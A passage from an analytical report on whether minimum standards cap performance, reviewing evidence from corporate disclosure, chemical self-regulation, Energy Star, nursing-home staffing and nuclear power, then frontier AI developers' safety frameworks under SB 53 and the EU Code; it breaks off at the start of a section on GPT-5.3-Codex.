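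Marquis and Toffel mainly studied which outside pressures reduce selective disclosure. They found that the companies doing the most environmental damage were less selective. A company whose environmental performance was one standard deviation worse scored about 0.10 lower on selective disclosure, or nearly half a standard deviation. Their explanation is that regulators, journalists and campaigners watch heavy polluters closely, so these companies are more likely to get caught. Another possible explanation is that heavy polluters often have one dominant pollutant, and reporting it automatically lowers the score. Marquis and Toffel adjusted for broad industry, which should remove part of that problem but perhaps not all.

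The country-level results partly support their explanation. Companies in general were not measurably more or less selective in countries with more environmental organisations or stronger civil liberties and political rights. But the gap in selectivity between heavy and light polluters was wider in those countries, as expected if scrutiny falls mostly on the worst performers. Companies were less selective in countries with closer ties to the rest of the world, though this result was not statistically significant under one alternative method.

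Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange scored 0.027 lower, a small difference on this scale. Marquis and Toffel think these companies absorb the stricter transparency norms of foreign markets. Self-selection could also explain the difference, if companies already comfortable with openness are more likely to list abroad.

The study provides little evidence on whether minimum standards become ceilings, because it compares companies with each other between 2004 and 2007, and no standard was introduced in those years whose effect could be measured. It does show that companies with the most to hide don't necessarily disclose the least when someone is watching them.

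### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in 2000 to encourage companies to behave responsibly. It has ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, describe how little a member has to do. The company's chief executive writes a letter of support, and the company then submits an annual progress report, which nobody at the Compact verifies. Each report must restate the company's support, describe practical steps in at least two of the four areas and include some measurement of outcomes. Until the Compact tightened the rules in 2009, a new member could go four years without submitting a report before being removed.

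The founders of the UN Global Compact kept entry easy so that companies with serious problems could join and improve, and they hoped that companies would learn from each other's good examples. Critics expected companies to use their association with the UN to look better without changing what they did, which the critics called bluewashing.

The UN Global Compact's annual review for 2008 cited a survey of 40 large companies, whose reports covered commitments and management systems more than performance and achievements.

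Berliner and Prakash studied what companies did rather than what they reported. They followed 2,950 US companies from 2000 to 2010, using ratings from a firm that scores companies on social responsibility. The ratings list "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy, and "concerns", such as hazardous waste or a recent labour controversy in the supply chain. Strengths mostly cost little to acquire, while concerns are expensive to remove. Treating the two differently is supported by earlier research from Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, who found that a company's environmental concerns were associated with its pollution but its environmental strengths were not.

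After joining, members gained about 1.1 more strengths than non-members over the same years. They also gained about 0.5 more concerns, so their record on costly matters got worse relative to other companies. In one statistical model, the gain in strengths wasn't significant, and the increase in concerns was significant only at a looser threshold.

Berliner and Prakash tested whether self-selection could explain their result. Companies that joined already had more strengths and more concerns than the rest, which suggests that some joined to repair their reputations. Comparing changes over time removes fixed differences between companies, but it doesn't account for joiners that were already getting worse. Berliner and Prakash therefore also matched each member with five similar non-members. In another test, they predicted whether a company would join from the number of other companies in its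 industry that had joined, at home and abroad. The result held in both tests.

These results still call for caution, partly because only 42 of the 2,950 companies were members. The industry test also assumes that a company's peers affect its record only by making it more likely to join. An industry-wide scandal would break that assumption by pushing many companies to join while also adding to their concerns. Joining could also attract attention from the raters, though Berliner and Prakash found signs of extra attention only to members' strengths, not to their concerns.

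If they are right about the cause, this result comes closer to a ceiling effect than anything else in the four regimes, because members' conduct on costly matters ended up worse than it would have been without the Compact. But the effect is on practice rather than disclosure, and it doesn't depend on companies stopping at the items on a list. In the four-developer model, the Compact gave companies full credit for a letter and an unchecked report, so they had little reason to spend money on anything harder. The more cautious reading is that members complied in ways that took little effort, and that some of the difference reflects which companies chose to join.

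### The UK Corporate Governance Code

The UK Corporate Governance Code sets out how listed companies should run their boards and pay their directors, among other things. Its provisions are voluntary, but the stock exchange listing rules require a company that departs from one to disclose this and explain why. This arrangement, known as "comply or explain", was meant to avoid imposing the same practices on every company. For example, a company can keep a chair who has served longer than the Code recommends if it tells shareholders why.

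The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator responsible for the Code, reviews a sample of annual reports every year. In 2020 it looked at 100 randomly chosen companies. In *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2021), the FRC criticized companies for still preferring "tick-box compliance" to good reporting and said too many tried to declare strict compliance. As a result, reports contained stock phrases that could appear in any company's report. An unexpectedly high number of companies claimed full compliance but couldn't demonstrate it in their reports, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FRC report on improving comply or explain reporting* (2021).

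The FRC criticised statements that a company had complied in full "other than where expressly stated below", because readers often had to search the whole annual report for the exception.

Companies had a clear reason to aim for full compliance, because only those that fall short of a provision have to explain themselves. Even a board with a sensible reason to do something different has to write a justification that investors may not like. The option to explain was designed for flexibility, but it can therefore push companies that are below the standard to meet it. As with any checklist, they get no credit for exceeding it.

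In another annual review, summarised by JD Supra, the FRC found more companies using the option to explain. In its 2023 review, as reported in FM magazine's *UK FRC*, it still found unexplained departures and boilerplate, and some companies gave only a date by which they would comply, without explaining why they had not yet complied. By its 2025 review, the FRC (2025) found that companies increasingly gave clear explanations specific to their circumstances. ICAEW's *Governance reporting* (2025) describes that review as broadly positive, though reporting on company culture remained weak.

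A rise in full compliance isn't necessarily a bad sign either. ISS's *The FRC's Annual Review of UK Corporate Governance Reporting* (2024) notes that fewer companies departed from the Code that year, mainly because more of them had brought executives' pension contributions into line with those of other staff, which was the purpose of the provision. A count of compliance statements alone would not distinguish this from companies complying to avoid having to explain.

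The FRC's reviews are evidence of low-effort compliance, which seems to have become less common after years of public criticism. They don't establish that the criticism caused the change. They also don't show whether any company had better governance than the Code required and then lowered its standards, because the FRC checked reports against the Code and didn't look for practices that went beyond it.

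### What the four regimes have in common

Where the standard gave companies a choice, they usually described arrangements more readily than results. Climate reports covered oversight before financial exposure, Compact members wrote more about commitments than performance, and UK companies claimed compliance they couldn't demonstrate. Environmental reporting is a partial exception, because the average company did disclose its more damaging impacts. A similar pattern in AI would be system cards that describe committees and review procedures at length but include little on how often safeguards failed.

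None of the studies tracked whether individual companies that exceeded a standard later fell back to it, so a ceiling effect on leaders could have gone unrecorded in any of the four regimes. The researchers reasonably used averages because they were studying hundreds or thousands of companies. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so someone can read every document.

The studies offer more evidence on whether outsiders keep reading closely once a standard exists, the assumption that decided the outcome in the four-developer model. In *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the climate language in 14,584 companies' annual reports from 2010 to 2020 was vague and how much was precise. They found that only one of the kinds of climate initiative they examined was associated with less use of vague language: targeted engagement,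 in which investors press particular companies. According to *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), the same research found that voluntary disclosure was often associated with more use of vague language. These are correlations, and investors may pick companies that are willing to respond. But they fit the finding that heavy polluters were most candid where campaigners were numerous, and the poor record of the Compact, where nobody checked the reports.

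None of this shows that publishing a standard makes outsiders read companies' disclosures less closely. Investors and campaigners kept pressing companies about climate change after the TCFD published its list, and the list may have helped them by making omissions easier to spot.

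## Did minimum standards hold back safety and quality in other industries?

Researchers have measured what companies did, as well as what they published, in chemicals (pounds of toxic emissions), home appliances (kilowatt-hours) and nursing homes (minutes of nursing care). In nursing homes, they could also check whether homes already above a standard dropped to it, which none of the studies of company reporting did.

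### Responsible Care

Responsible Care is the American chemical industry's code of conduct. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, launched it in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the association had to adopt it.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes the code as having ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but no limit on pollution. A company could meet the requirement to work on reducing waste, for example, by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

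King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. Their data came from the toxic emissions reports that US plants have to file with the government, and covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

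The companies that joined were dirtier than others of their size and type. After 1990 they also improved more slowly than non-members, though the gap was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This stricter method relies on companies joining or leaving, and few did after 1990. King and Lenox call the evidence that membership slowed improvement weak, but they are more confident that membership didn't speed it up.

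They also compared the years before and after the programme began, which is a closer test of whether a standard slows progress. In the late 1980s, members and non-members were cutting their emissions at roughly the same rate. From 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members but by less than 2 points for members. This difference did remain under the stricter method.

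So members kept improving at their old pace while the rest of the industry sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators towards companies outside it. They say membership could also act as a "smoke screen", because it made companies look alike and gave each one something to cite in its defence after an accident. The same mechanism produced a ceiling in the four-developer model, where developers got credit for joining rather than for doing well. But this explanation is a guess, because King and Lenox measured emissions, not how closely anyone was watching the companies.

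Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, doubt that these comparisons can settle the matter. Companies choose whether to join, and if those that do find it unusually hard to cut pollution, the programme will look worse than it is. They also distrust the figures King and Lenox used to track changes in production, because a plant whose output fell by 20% was supposed to report a ratio of 0.8 but might report 8 or 80.

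Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for factors that make a company more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, and when Dow joins, its Louisiana plant joins too. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to change anything in Louisiana. If Louisiana plants in this position pollute more or less than similar plants elsewhere, the programme is the likely cause. The method fails if companies use what they learn at one plant to clean up another, though the researchers ran statistical checks for this.

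An early draft, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found no reduction in pollution relative to output, and some versions of the analysis showed a 7–9% increase in toxic air pollution. The final estimate, from a larger set of plants, was that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year at the time, so the increase offset about three and a half years of normal progress.

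*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two researchers, found the opposite for accidents. Membership reduced them by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69%, though a different method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. The results for accidents and emissions may differ because accidents make the news and damage the whole industry's reputation, while a plant's routine emissions rarely do. If so, companies worked on the part of the code that outsiders could easily see.

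#### What outside certification changed

The obvious remedy was to have third parties check compliance. Andrew King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the more successful industry programmes often do this, and that his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care to improve. From 2005, Responsible Care required every member to get outside certification.

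Certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

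A modest benefit can fail to reach statistical significance, especially for accidents, which are rare. But certification could plausibly have little effect here, because the original codes required programmes and procedures rather than results. If auditors check the same kinds of things, a company can pass without reducing its emissions.

### Energy Star

Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, has the precise threshold that Responsible Care lacked. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) studied how refrigerator makers responded to it. Federal rules cap each refrigerator's electricity use based on its size and features. To earn the label, a model had to use at least 10% less than this cap until 2004, then 15% less, and 20% less from April 2008. A model with a cap of 500 kilowatt-hours a year, for example, had to use 400 or less under the 2008 rule.

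To look for bunching, Houde calculated how far each model was below its own legal maximum and plotted how many models fell at each percentage. The plot had spikes at the legal limit and at the Energy Star line, with few models beyond the Energy Star line. When the government moved that line, the second spike moved too. Manufacturers brought out models that met a new requirement in the year it was announced, and they dropped models that had lost the label. These changes rule out the possibility that models clustered at 15% or 20% only because those levels were convenient for engineers.

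The size of a spike is the number of models at the line minus the number we would expect there if the line didn't exist. Suppose 60 out of 200 models use exactly 20% less than the legal maximum, while only about 5 use each nearby percentage, such as 18% or 19% less. About 55 models are then at the line because of the label. But, as with bunching in disclosure, the size of the spike doesn't show whether manufacturers improved models that would otherwise have used 12% less or cut costs on models that would have used 28% less.

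Data on refrigerators from before the Energy Star label help only a little here. In an earlier draft of *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde (2013) found that in 1995 most models just met the legal limit and some were 5–20% better. Energy Star was extended to refrigerators in 1997, but the spread of models was much the same in 1999. Houde thinks manufacturers didn't yet believe that buyers cared about the label. On this view, the Energy Star threshold wasn't enough to cause bunching unless buyers rewarded models that met it.

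The way buyers reward efficiency gives manufacturers a reason to stop improving it once a refrigerator qualifies for the Energy Star label. Some buyers compare energy costs in detail, using a separate label that shows them. Others only check for Energy Star, and many ignore energy altogether. A buyer who only checks for Energy Star pays more for a refrigerator that saves 20% than for one that saves 19%, but no more for one that saves 30%.

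The government provided a small test of this in January 2010, when it took the label away from 21 refrigerator models because of faulty testing. Their list prices fell by about 4.5% relative to models that kept the label. The refrigerators hadn't changed, though some of the drop may be due to the corrected energy-cost labels they also had to carry.

Houde found that few products exceeded the requirement unless the government had announced a stricter one. This is some evidence that manufacturers could have done better than they usually did, but it doesn't show that they would have done so in a market with no label. They may even have held improvements back to avoid a tougher requirement, as in theoretical models where a leading firm acts before the regulator does.

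*The Incidence of Coarse Certification* (Houde, 2018) simulates the refrigerator market without the Energy Star label. In the simulation, manufacturers sell more refrigerators that just meet the legal limit, but also a few that are so much more efficient than Energy Star requires that average efficiency rises. If this is right, Energy Star acted as a ceiling, because it raised the efficiency of some refrigerators but held others back by more.

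But the 2013 draft reached the opposite conclusion. In its simulation, without the Energy Star label, manufacturers mostly offer refrigerators that just meet the legal limit, so the label saves energy. The estimated benefit was $889 million a year, most of it profit for the companies. The two simulations cover the same market and have the same author. The results depend largely on how many buyers would pay attention to energy costs without a simple label to look for, and the later simulation assumes enough would to make very efficient refrigerators profitable.

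Even in the later version, Houde found that the label could leave society better off if energy was cheap or the requirement was very strict. I put more weight on the bunching, which is visible in the data, than on either estimate of its net effect.

 

Not every kind of appliance clustered at the Energy Star requirement. In late 2012, dishwashers did so less clearly than refrigerators and room air conditioners. Every clothes washer that the main US retailers sold met the requirement, and several beat it by a wide margin.

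### Nursing homes

Staffing rules for US nursing homes offer a more direct test, because researchers know how much nursing care each home provided before its state changed the rule. These rules are mandatory, unlike Responsible Care and Energy Star, so they are closer to California's SB 53 than to the Seoul commitments.

Sixteen states introduced or raised minimum staffing levels for nursing homes between 1998 and 2001. *The Effects of State Minimum Staffing Standards on Staffing, Quality of Care* (Park, 2007) compared homes in those states with homes elsewhere, using data on 15,217 homes. It followed each home over time and separated homes that were below the next year's requirement in at least one year from those that were always above it.

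| Type of home | Lasting change in nursing time per resident per day |
|---|---|
| Below the new minimum, nonprofit | 12.4 minutes more |
| Below the new minimum, for-profit | 2.0 minutes more |
| Already above it, nonprofit | No significant change |
| Already above it, for-profit | 2.9 minutes less |

The last row shows the pattern a ceiling effect would produce. For-profit homes that already exceeded the rule cut back after it came in, and Park mentions that such homes may treat the minimum as a maximum. But the cut is barely statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from no change to a loss of about six minutes.

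It is also very small. Homes above the rule provided about 200 minutes of nursing a day on average, and three minutes is 1.5% of that. Most states with a minimum set it between two and three hours, so an average home in those states would have had to cut at least 20 minutes to reach the minimum.

Park offers another possible reason for the cut. In 1998 Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, changed how it paid nursing homes, which put pressure on them to reduce skilled staff. This happened in every state, so it would explain the result only if it hit for-profit homes harder in the states that were also changing their rules. On the other hand, the last row may understate the cut. A home that started above the minimum and later fell below it would count as low-staffed, so the row leaves out some of the homes that cut the most.

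Care in the better-staffed homes didn't get measurably worse. In for-profit homes with staffing above the required minimum, the share of residents in physical restraints fell by about 1.2 percentage points (the average across all homes was 12%), and inspectors found about 15% fewer violations. Rates of pressure sores didn't change significantly. Several states introduced other measures to improve care at the same time, so the staffing rules may not have caused the improvements.

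Studies of individual states mostly show how minimum standards affected the nursing homes with the least staff. *Government Regulation and the Quality of Healthcare* (Matsudaira, 2014) found that Californian homes added staff in proportion to how far they were below a new minimum, but that patients' outcomes didn't improve. California raised its minimum again in 2018, from 3.2 to 3.5 hours per resident per day. *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?* (Bowblis and Brunt, 2024) compared the state with its neighbours and found that total nursing time rose by 0.184 hours, or 4.8%. The average rose even though those figures imply that the average home was already providing about 3.8 hours, more than the new rule required.

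California and Ohio set minimum staffing levels for nursing homes that counted an hour from a nurse aide the same as an hour from a registered nurse, and didn't count support staff outside direct care. Total nursing hours rose by about 5%, but homes shifted towards aides, who cost less, and employed fewer support staff. An AI developer could similarly answer more of the questions on a list while putting less work into each answer.

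Two states have also lowered or removed their minimums, which should have raised staffing if the minimums were holding nursing homes back. In 2022 Florida cut required nurse aide time from 2.5 hours to 2. *Reducing minimum direct care staffing requirements in Florida nursing homes* (Peterson and Jester, 2025) found that aide time fell from 2.55 hours to 2.33 between April 2021 and October 2022, and total nursing care fell from 3.93 hours to 3.60. The study didn't compare Florida with other states, so a general shortage of staff could explain some of the decline. Staffing didn't fall when Missouri dropped its staffing ratio, according to the Center for Medicare Advocacy, which campaigns for patients. Perhaps Missouri's minimum had been too low to affect staffing, while Florida's had kept some homes from cutting theirs.

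A low minimum can have almost no effect. Ohio set aside $13 million in 2002 to help nursing homes meet its new rule, but only 19 applied and the state spent about $1 million. A high minimum can also have little effect if nobody enforces it. Park estimates that Arkansas required 3.9 hours of care per resident per day in 2001 and that only 4% of its medium-sized homes provided that much. Across all states with minimums, 83% of nonprofit homes of this size complied that year, but only 58% of for-profit ones did.

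The rules don't appear to have driven homes out of business, which was the danger in Lutz's model, where a standard removes a competitor. A study of nearly 6,900 homes in 22 states found higher staffing and no increase in closures, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

On the whole, homes that were above the minimum stayed above it. One likely reason is that they had extra staff because of things a new rule doesn't change, such as sicker residents. In terms of the four-developer model, the penalty for falling short added to the old incentives rather than replacing them. Whether an AI disclosure standard would work the same way depends on why the leading developers disclose more than they have to.

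### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. In October the commission reported that the industry and its regulator had come to equate meeting the rules with being safe. The rules were detailed and binding, unlike a vague voluntary code, and they were so long and complicated that complying with them took up much of the attention and effort that should have gone into safety itself.

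The commission wanted the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The companies that ran nuclear plants had already begun to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect each plant, usually about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants. They grade each plant from 1, the best, to 5 by comparing it with the best practice in the industry, not just with the government's rules, so a plant that meets every regulation can still get a poor grade.

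INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it presents them to the chief executives of its member companies, so the head of a badly run plant has to face their peers. Poor grades can also raise a company's premiums with the insurer that the members jointly own. As a last resort, INPO can go to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. By the time King and Lenox wrote, it had done so twice, and in one case the commission shut the plant down.

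US plants became more reliable after 1979, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, judged that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But its share of the improvement is hard to determine, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also note that in industries with few companies, almost all of them tend to join such a programme at once, which leaves no outsiders to compare them with.

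King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, list the conditions that helped INPO and that the chemical industry lacked. Nuclear power had fewer companies, so they could monitor each other more easily. Government regulation limited competition between them, which made it easier to share problems and pay for improvements. The regulator could punish any company that ignored INPO. The companies also had an unusually strong interest in each other's safety, since another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them.

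Frontier AI has few companies too, and a disaster at one could hurt the rest. But the developers compete hard, and an inspector on loan from a rival would see the research they most want to keep secret. A fine under SB 53 is also a much weaker threat than the shutdown of a reactor.

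## Have AI developers treated published standards as the most they need to do?

Many developers haven't reached the minimum. Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, including four that joined after the summit, but by December 2025 only twelve had published a safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares those twelve frameworks on nine elements. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a process for updates. Three have no thresholds for dangerous capabilities and four have no conditions for halting development, although signatories had promised both.

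Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, the three companies without thresholds, fell short of the standards, so the standards can't have held them back. None of the three competes to train the most capable models. Whether developers treat standards as a maximum is mainly a question about Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which had more to lose when the standards arrived.

### What the scoring studies measured

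The most detailed assessment of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention it and 100% if the framework covered it as well as possible. Phrases like "we may consider" earned less than firm promises.

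Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best score achieved on each criterion would score 51%.

| Part of risk management | Median company | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
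| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The gap between 18% and 51% shows that at least one company was willing to publish each of the stronger commitments, so a competitor can't easily call any one of them impossible. It doesn't show that one company could manage all of them. If company A scores 80% on audits and 0% on whistleblowing, and company B does the reverse, each averages 40%, but a composite of their best scores averages 80%. Some of the best scores may also have been easy to earn. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the leading five, and Stelling and colleagues note that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write. G42, an Emirati company, scored 90% for promising annual external audits. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

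The companies also share many of the same omissions. If each of the twelve had fully met a random 18% of the criteria, the twelve together would have met about 91% of them, but the actual composite was 51%. Part of the difference arises because most scores were for partial credit. But no company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and none scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk it hadn't already named.

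The last gap is the loss of a commitment that OpenAI once made. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its safety framework, included a team to find new categories of risk, and OpenAI admitted in it that the existing categories were almost certainly incomplete. The version that Stelling and colleagues scored had no such commitment. The change resembles a developer limiting its attention to the risks a standard lists, but OpenAI made it before either California's SB 53 or the EU's Code of Practice was final, so it could not have been cutting its framework down to the list in either one.

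None of these scores directly measures a ceiling effect, because they come from one point in time and there is no record of what the companies would have written without the Seoul commitments. The scores also cover only frameworks, so a company can score low even if it tests its models thoroughly and describes the tests in system cards. It can also score high by promising a lot, even if it does little.

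The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a Stanford-led group of researchers, has appeared several times and covers disclosure much more broadly, including training data, computing and how people use the models. Ten developers averaged 37 out of 100 in the first edition, in October 2023. Fourteen averaged 58 in May 2024, and the average fell to 40 in December 2025.

The three averages don't measure quite the same thing, so their rise and fall doesn't necessarily mean that developers disclosed more and then retreated. In 2024 the researchers kept their 100 indicators but asked developers to submit reports, which brought out previously unpublished information. In 2025 they changed many of the indicators and added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. Suppose a developer satisfies 58 indicators, and the researchers replace 20 of those with harder ones that it doesn't satisfy. Its score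 drops to 38 although it has withdrawn nothing. Comparing results on each indicator that stayed the same would give much better evidence than the averages.

One result from 2025 is less sensitive to this problem because it compares companies within a single edition. IBM scored 95, xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14, and the large frontier developers scored in between. The researchers suggested that these developers disclose enough to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to lead. If that is right, they would be treating the expected level of disclosure as a maximum, though a company that had never thought about the index could also end up in the middle.

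### How the frameworks changed as the laws arrived

EU duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both companies' new versions scored lower than the old ones.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. In version 3.0 the threshold was "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Version 2.0 named three internal councils that would oversee decisions, while version 3.0 mentions only an "appropriate governance function". The company had said it would update its safety arguments after further testing, but changed this to say it may do so if necessary. It also added a provision that lets it consider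 how much risk a model adds relative to what competitors have already released.

xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. It also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The August version omitted the thresholds and the commitment to outside testing of safeguards, and xAI said only that it "may" notify law enforcement.

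Both companies cut commitments they had previously made, which counts as evidence under the first test for a ceiling effect. The timing of the cuts fits the EU Code reasonably well, but their content doesn't. The Code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, so a company trimming its framework to match the Code would have kept its numbers and dropped something else. Competition explains the changes at least as well as the Code does, particularly the new provision about competitors' models. Neither company published a justification with its changes, and Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can simplify a public document while its internal practice stays the same or improves.

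Under the Code, a company gives the EU's AI Office its full framework and may publish only a summary. Companies could therefore also have stopped publishing some details that they still give to the regulator, and outsiders could not tell this from dropping those details altogether.

Developers' safety documents have moved towards the legal categories of risk. The EU Code requires companies to consider four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Among the twelve policies METR compared in December 2025, only Google DeepMind's covered all four. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but the document the company wrote for regulators in 2026 uses exactly the Code's four categories.

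This convergence added some disclosure, since OpenAI now has to say what it does about manipulation, but the company has said little. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects to rely on monitoring after release. The tiers for loss of control are also mostly exploratory.

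A company that wants to cover the legal headings can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which provides sample text for a hypothetical developer and marks which passages derive from the Code and which from SB 53. METR warned that it didn't believe the template was state-of-the-art or would reduce risks to acceptable levels. Signatories to the Code commit to a state-of-the-art framework, so filling in the headings isn't supposed to be enough. The template may still have made developers' documents more alike, although there is no public evidence that any developer copied it.

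The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

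The timing makes the new laws the most likely cause of the frameworks' growth, but we can't be very confident of this without a leading developer that the laws didn't affect, to see whether its framework grew too. Meta comes closest because it refused to sign the Code. But as METR explains in its guide to the two regimes, a company that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies with the EU's AI Act, and Meta is also subject to SB 53.

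California has also not settled how much detail it will require. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes this as one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. If officials accept thin frameworks in the first round, companies will learn that thin frameworks are enough.

### One document for the law and another for everything else

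At least two developers now keep their legal compliance document separate from a voluntary policy, and Anthropic was the first to do so. On 19 December 2025 it became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It wrote a new Frontier Compliance Framework for the law instead of submitting the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had been updating since 2023. Anthropic said in its announcement that the older policy would remain voluntary and describe what it thought best practice should be, even where this went beyond legal requirements.

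OpenAI similarly released a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 that is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws and is identified as the company's framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it. When announcing the new document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices "that go beyond current legal requirements".

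The two compliance documents are among the clearest cases of companies aiming for the minimum. For critics, they also show what is wrong with the law. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter rules, calls Anthropic's arrangement a "dual-track system" of detailed but non-binding commitments alongside vague binding ones. She describes the compliance framework as significantly thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Stelling and colleagues did not criticize Anthropic for this, but they also judged the voluntary policy more comprehensive and scored it instead.

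OpenAI's two documents differ in a similar way, though they share much of their wording. The top tier for biological weapons in the compliance document is nearly identical to the "Critical" level in the voluntary Preparedness Framework. But in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt further development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the compliance document's section on safety mitigations, the firm promise is that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

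Whether this counts as a ceiling depends on whether one measures disclosure or enforceable promises. The public has two documents where it used to have one, so disclosure hasn't fallen. But the Attorney General can enforce only the smaller set of promises. One would expect this result if each specific promise adds legal risk and no legal benefit, as in the earlier example of a developer choosing between promising 95% review and "appropriate" review.

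Writing a separate document to comply with the law may even protect the voluntary policy. If SB 53 had applied to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy directly, the company's lawyers would have had a reason to cut it back. Anthropic did weaken the policy in February 2026, but for other reasons. Version 3.0 dropped the company's commitment to pause development on its own if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Neither Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, nor Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, blamed a disclosure standard. As Gallagher recounts, Karnofsky said the original policy had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Kaplan said the company couldn't make one-sided commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

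The episode does show a limit to what the law protects. In December, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". But the duty to publish and justify changes applies only to the framework the law requires, and the pause commitment was in Anthropic's voluntary one. Anthropic explained the change at length anyway, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company will keep using separate documents where regulators require something the policy doesn't cover.

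### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) said that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but couldn't rule it out, and was therefore "activating the associated safeguards".

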